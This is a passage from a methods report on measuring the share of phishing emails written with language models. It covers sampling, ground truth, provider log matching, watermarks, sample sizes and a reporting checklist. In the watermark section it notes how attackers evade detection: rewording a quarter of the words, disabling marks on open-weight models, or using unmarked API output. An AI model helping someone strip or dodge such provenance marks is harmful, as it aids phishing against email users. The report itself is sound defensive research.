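The best place to sample is after a provider's server has accepted a message but before its content filter has judged it. For mail that the server refuses, the provider can only report the amount. Researchers also have to identify the phishing in the sample. They can sample caught and delivered phishing separately and weight the results by the total number of emails in each group. In the earlier filtering example, 39% of the 690 caught emails and 10% of the 310 delivered ones were LLM-written, and weighting gives the true share of 30%.

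Delivered phishing is hard to find. If those 310 emails sat among 100,000 legitimate ones, a random sample of 1,000 delivered messages would contain about three. Providers could recheck delivered mail a few weeks later, once users have reported some of the phishing and blocklists include more of the links. That would still miss many requests for gift cards or wire transfers, which contain no link, so people would have to read a sample of the messages this didn't flag.

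A study needs mail from more than one provider, because different providers' customers receive different mail. If two providers find 10% and 40%, the study should publish both figures, since the 25% average describes neither provider's mail. Researchers who can't get unfiltered mail can still do useful work if they say which narrower population they studied. For example, Park and colleagues write that their percentages describe the emails reported to APWG and not all phishing.

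The sampling period matters just as much. The AI share in Hoxhunt's data went from 4% to 56% to 40% in three consecutive months, so a study of any one month would have poorly represented the other two. Twelve monthly samples, chosen in advance and scored with the same version of each detector, would show whether such a jump lasts.

### Emails with too little text

Some phishing emails are too short for anyone to tell whether a model wrote them, and a study that drops them without saying so makes its estimate look more certain than it is. If 30% of emails are too short and models wrote an estimated 20% of the rest, the share for all phishing could be anywhere from 14%, if people wrote every short email, to 44%, if models did.

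Researchers can leave fewer emails unjudged by reading the text in attachments. When an email with a PDF had no pretext in its message text, Park and colleagues found one in the PDF 98.9% of the time. For images, the figure was 55.9%. Analysts should score only what the recipient sees. Park and colleagues did this by deleting any part of an email that its code marked as hidden.

### Four sources of ground truth

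Researchers need ground truth, meaning emails whose authorship they know without using a detector. They need human-written emails to measure the false-positive rate and LLM-written ones to measure sensitivity.

Mail from before ChatGPT is the easiest source of human writing for a company that kept it. Outsiders mostly have the old public collections, and phishing has changed since. Park and colleagues' comparison uses emails from the Nazario collection dated 2015 to 2025. Among the invoice lures, the share asking the victim to call or text rose from 6.7% to 46.9% over that period, so a false-positive rate measured on old invoice lures is a poor guide to the rate for the kind now most common. Researchers can reweight the old emails to match today's mix of pretexts and requests, but this does not correct for new wording within each type.

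Park and colleagues also used a check that a prevalence study could borrow. Before treating differences between Nazario's older emails and APWG's recent ones as change over time, they compared the two collections for 2025, the year both cover. Account and invoice lures were similar in both, which made it less likely that the collections simply gather different mail.

Phishing changes over time, so a detector's false-positive rate should be measured on current human-written phishing. Nobody has a reliable supply, because a criminal may have used a model for any recent email. Researchers could pay people, including non-native speakers of English, to write phishing emails on computers without AI tools. Measuring a false-positive rate of about 3% to within one percentage point takes roughly 1,120 emails, or some 370 hours of work at 20 minutes each. The larger problem is that paid writers are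 not criminals, and may write more carefully or imitate what they think a scam looks like. Police could perhaps supply dated drafts from seized computers, though these would be few and would come only from criminals who were caught.

Researchers usually generate LLM-written examples themselves, which is cheap and involves little private data. Toth and colleagues published their scripts and prompts, so another team could rerun them with a newer model. Pajola and colleagues built a generator that produces emails to a user's specification in several languages.

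A wrong guess about what attackers ask language models to do can halve the estimate. In the invented mailbox, the detector caught 90% of fully generated lures and 30% of assisted ones, and flagged 15.9% of all emails. The table shows the corrected estimates for different guesses.

| Assumed mix of LLM text | Sensitivity | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| All fully generated | 90% | 14.8% |
| Half generated, half assisted | 60% | 22.6% |
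| 8 generated to 22 assisted (the true mix) | 46% | 30.0% |

A study should measure its detector's sensitivity separately for emails that a model generated, translated, reworded or polished, and show how its prevalence estimate changes with the mix of these uses. The cases OpenAI has published suggest that translation should make up a large share of that mix.

### Provider logs and watermarks

An AI company could search its stored outputs for a match to a phishing email. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, explains that the search can compare meaning as well as wording, so it often still works after someone has paraphrased the text. Only the model's owner can run this search, and storing what users generate raises privacy concerns.

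Providers already keep some of this text to monitor abuse, but not for long. *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023) noted that OpenAI stored ChatGPT conversations for a month even when users opted out of chat history. It also argued that detecting AI text could justify overriding deletion requests under the EU's data protection law, which would be a large exception. If a criminal wrote a lure with ChatGPT in March and sent it in June, there would probably be no stored copy to match it against.

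The search could also produce false matches, because many honest people ask models for a password reminder or an overdue-payment notice, and a human-written lure may resemble one of the answers. The search must also leave out users' prompts. Park and colleagues sent OpenAI's systems millions of phishing emails to sort, and ordinary users paste in suspicious messages to ask whether they are scams, so a search that included prompts would find emails that no model wrote. Researchers could measure the false-match rate by running the same search on phishing emails from 2021.

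Watermarks are the newer option. A watermarked model favours certain words in a pattern that the company's detector can recognise, without adding hidden characters. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), the duty began on 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

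AI companies mark their models' text unevenly. Anthropic applies its marks worldwide (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide as EU transparency rules*), but it promises marking at launch only for models released since 2 August (Anthropic, *How Claude marks AI-generated content*). OpenAI chose to mark ChatGPT text only in the EU and to let API customers opt in (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*). A scam centre in Cambodia would therefore usually get unmarked text from ChatGPT, and criminals using the API have no reason to opt in. Someone running an open-weight model can switch marking off or choose a model without it.

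Text length also limits detection. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that drafters of the EU code discussed a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, with providers. Many phishing emails are shorter. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages when set to flag 1% of unmarked text by mistake.

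In a sample of 1,000 phishing emails of that length, 100 of them from a model that marks its text, the detector would find 80 of the 100 and wrongly flag 9 of the others, so about one flagged email in ten would be a mistake. If the attackers had changed a quarter of the words, it would find 17 and still wrongly flag 9, so about a third of the flagged emails would be mistakes.

Southern (2026) explains in *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* that a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text. A watermark can also come from using a model to proofread or translate, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), so a watermark study would count some emails that the definition above excludes.

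Watermarks are a poor way to count LLM-written phishing directly, but they could be very useful for calibration. Researchers could run ordinary detectors on watermarked phishing emails caught in the wild, which would measure sensitivity on text that criminals' models really produced, without guessing at prompts. Those emails would be the longer and less edited ones, which are easier to detect, so the measured sensitivity would probably be too high and the resulting prevalence estimate too low.

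Few researchers could currently try this. Anthropic gives a limited set of users access to its detection tool on request. Scott Aaronson, who used to work at OpenAI, told EUobserver that he was "disappointed" at the lack of effective detection tools for the public (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

| Ground truth | What it measures | Main cost | Where it fails |
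|---|---|---|---|
| Mail from before ChatGPT | False-positive rate | Low for companies with archives | Phishing has changed since 2022 |
| New emails by supervised writers | False-positive rate | Hundreds of hours for each language | Writers aren't criminals |
| Emails that researchers generate | Sensitivity | Low | Depends on guesses about models and prompts |
| Matches in provider logs | Sensitivity, and a minimum share | Needs the provider's cooperation; privacy | Short retention; no logs for models that attackers run themselves |
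| Watermarked emails | Sensitivity | Access to companies' detectors | Short or edited text; unmarked models |

A good study would use at least two of these for each error rate. Old mail and newly written mail would probably give different false-positive rates, and the difference would show how much to trust either one.

### Several detectors, and error rates for each kind of email

Detectors built on the same idea tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement between two probability tests is weak evidence that either is right. Using a trained classifier, a probability test and a corpus-level estimate together would be more informative. The study should report a corrected figure for each. If these are 18%, 22% and 35%, readers learn more from seeing all three than from an average with a narrow interval.

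A study also needs to measure error rates separately for each kind of email. Three length bands and four languages make twelve groups, and at 1,120 human-written emails per group, measuring false positives alone would take about 13,400 emails. Few teams could afford to have people write that many, so most would have to use old mail for some groups or study fewer languages.

### How many emails

Suppose the true share is about 20% and the researchers want to be within 3 points of it, with 95% confidence. If every email were independent and the detector never made a mistake, they would need

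1.96² × 0.20 × 0.80 / 0.03² = 683 emails.

Detector errors increase the required sample to about 1,080 emails if the detector has 80% sensitivity and a 3% false-positive rate, both known exactly. Estimating those rates from 1,000 LLM-written and 1,120 human-written emails would widen the margin of error only slightly, from 3.0 to 3.2 percentage points.

Campaigns matter much more. Emails in one campaign usually have the same author, so a second email from it adds very little. Statisticians express the resemblance as an intra-campaign correlation, which is 0 when emails in a campaign are no more alike than any others and 1 when every campaign is entirely LLM-written or entirely human-written. The design effect is the factor by which the sample has to grow:

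design effect = 1 + (campaign size − 1) × correlation

For campaigns of 20 emails and a within-campaign correlation of 0.9, the design effect, which is the factor by which clustering increases the required sample size, is 1 + 19 × 0.9, or 18.1. The researchers then need about 12,400 emails from some 620 campaigns.

| Assumptions | Emails needed |
|---|---|
| Independent emails, perfect detector | 683 |
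| Independent emails, 80% sensitivity and 3% false positives | 1,080 |
| Campaigns of 20, perfect detector | 12,400 |
| Campaigns of 20, 80% sensitivity and 3% false positives | 19,600 |
| Campaigns averaging 20 but very unequal, perfect detector | 123,000 |

The fourth row assumes that a detector's flags are as correlated within a campaign as authorship is. In the last row, the standard deviation of campaign size is three times the average, which is not extreme. For the attacker that KnowBe4 calls Tektite Vulture, a single campaign of 8,037 emails is enough to raise the ratio to about six.

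The penalty applies when whole campaigns enter a sample together, as when researchers take all the phishing that reached certain mailboxes in one week. A provider that draws 683 emails at random from an archive of ten million, made up of campaigns of 20, will hardly ever pick two from the same campaign. That sample is large enough to describe the archive. It provides little evidence about attackers in general, or about next month, if a few hundred campaigns supplied most of the archive. A published interval should therefore reflect the number of campaigns, and analysts can achieve this by resampling whole campaigns instead of single emails.

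To count campaigns, analysts should group emails by things a model doesn't reword, such as links, phone numbers and payment addresses. This works unevenly. In Park and colleagues' archive, 17.2% of the cryptocurrency wallets appeared in more than one email and accounted for three quarters of all wallet mentions, so wallets connect many extortion emails. But extortionists asking for Litecoin mostly used a new address each time, and the ten most common phone numbers covered only 10.7% of the PDFs that contained one. The study should give the share of phishing written with language models both by email and by campaign, because one very large campaign can distort the share by email. A share by attacker is better given as a range.

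### Who could run it

Google and Microsoft see enough mail before filtering to draw the sample, but both sell AI models and security products, so they have a stake in the results. Smaller security companies see only the mail that reaches their own filters. Universities are independent but don't have access to the mail. The best arrangement would be for academics to work with several companies, and Barracuda's work with Columbia and Chicago shows that at least one company will cooperate.

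Privacy law and customer contracts are the main obstacles to sharing email with researchers, since a business customer may have agreed to scanning for its own protection but not for research. Park and colleagues worked under a data-sharing agreement with APWG. They removed recipients' addresses and other reporting details before analysis and published only totals and cleaned-up examples. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* also drew on APWG's collection, so APWG already has a way to give researchers access, though only to mail that people report.

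Companies unwilling to release any emails could run the researchers' software themselves. For each month, language and length range, a company would report the number of phishing emails, the number too short to judge and the number each detector flagged. The researchers would apply the same corrections to every company's counts. An auditor would need to check some emails on site, because a company could otherwise change what it labels as phishing without anyone noticing.

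Companies also worry that attackers will learn from a published method. The danger is small if the detector only measures prevalence, since an attacker gains nothing by fooling it. The danger is greater if a filter uses the same signals, and Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) suggests that machine authorship could be a useful indicator for filters. A study could publish its definition, sampling plan and error rates, and share the exact thresholds and word lists only with the auditor.

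### Linking AI companies and email companies

Matching phishing emails to provider logs needs an arrangement that doesn't seem to exist. Most proposals from 2025 and 2026 cover related problems. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, welcomes OpenAI's reports on malicious use but argues that outside researchers should get data they can study themselves. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reports of flaws in AI systems, found little evidence that developers share these reports with competitors and no machine-readable standard for analysing them together.

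Sharing among AI companies has advanced further. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) records an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to exchange information on threats and vulnerabilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the signatories. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where frontier AI developers, data centre operators and national security agencies would share threat intelligence. The US government's AI Action Plan proposes a similar centre for critical infrastructure sectors that use AI. Email companies are not among the groups listed for the first centre, although some would probably qualify for the second.

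The Linux Foundation's 2026 proposal for an AI incident exchange would have members report an incident to the exchange within four business days and publish a preliminary report within 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The proposal responds to incidents involving AI agents, but phishing research would need similar deadlines. If an email company took 30 days to pass on a phishing email, the AI company would often have already deleted the matching output.

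Existing companies could run a small pilot. An email company could take a random sample of recent phishing, remove the recipients' details and send it to an AI company within days. The AI company would search its stored outputs from before each email's date and report only the number of matches in each range of email lengths and the false-match rate measured on old mail. Google could try this alone, since it runs both Gmail and Gemini. The result would be a minimum estimate of how much of the sample was written with one AI company's models. Minimums from several companies could be added together only after removing emails that matched in more than one company's logs.

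### A checklist for reporting a prevalence figure

Anyone publishing a share of phishing written with language models should state:

- what counted as AI use, and whether that includes translated, reworded and proofread text
- what counted as phishing, and whether BEC and spam are in the total
- whose mail it was, in which languages, and whether the sample came from before or after filtering
- the dates, and whether the researchers chose them before seeing results
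- how many emails they sampled, how they drew them, and how many duplicates they removed
- the share with too little text to judge, and the range if that share were all human-written or all LLM-written
- whether they scored hidden text and the text in images and attachments
- which detectors they used, in which versions
- the source of the human-written and LLM-written test emails, and the error rates by length and language
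- the flagged share as well as the corrected estimate, with an interval that allows for campaigns and for uncertain error rates
- the share by email and by campaign, and by attacker if they can estimate it
- who paid for the work, who held the data, and which parts an outsider checked
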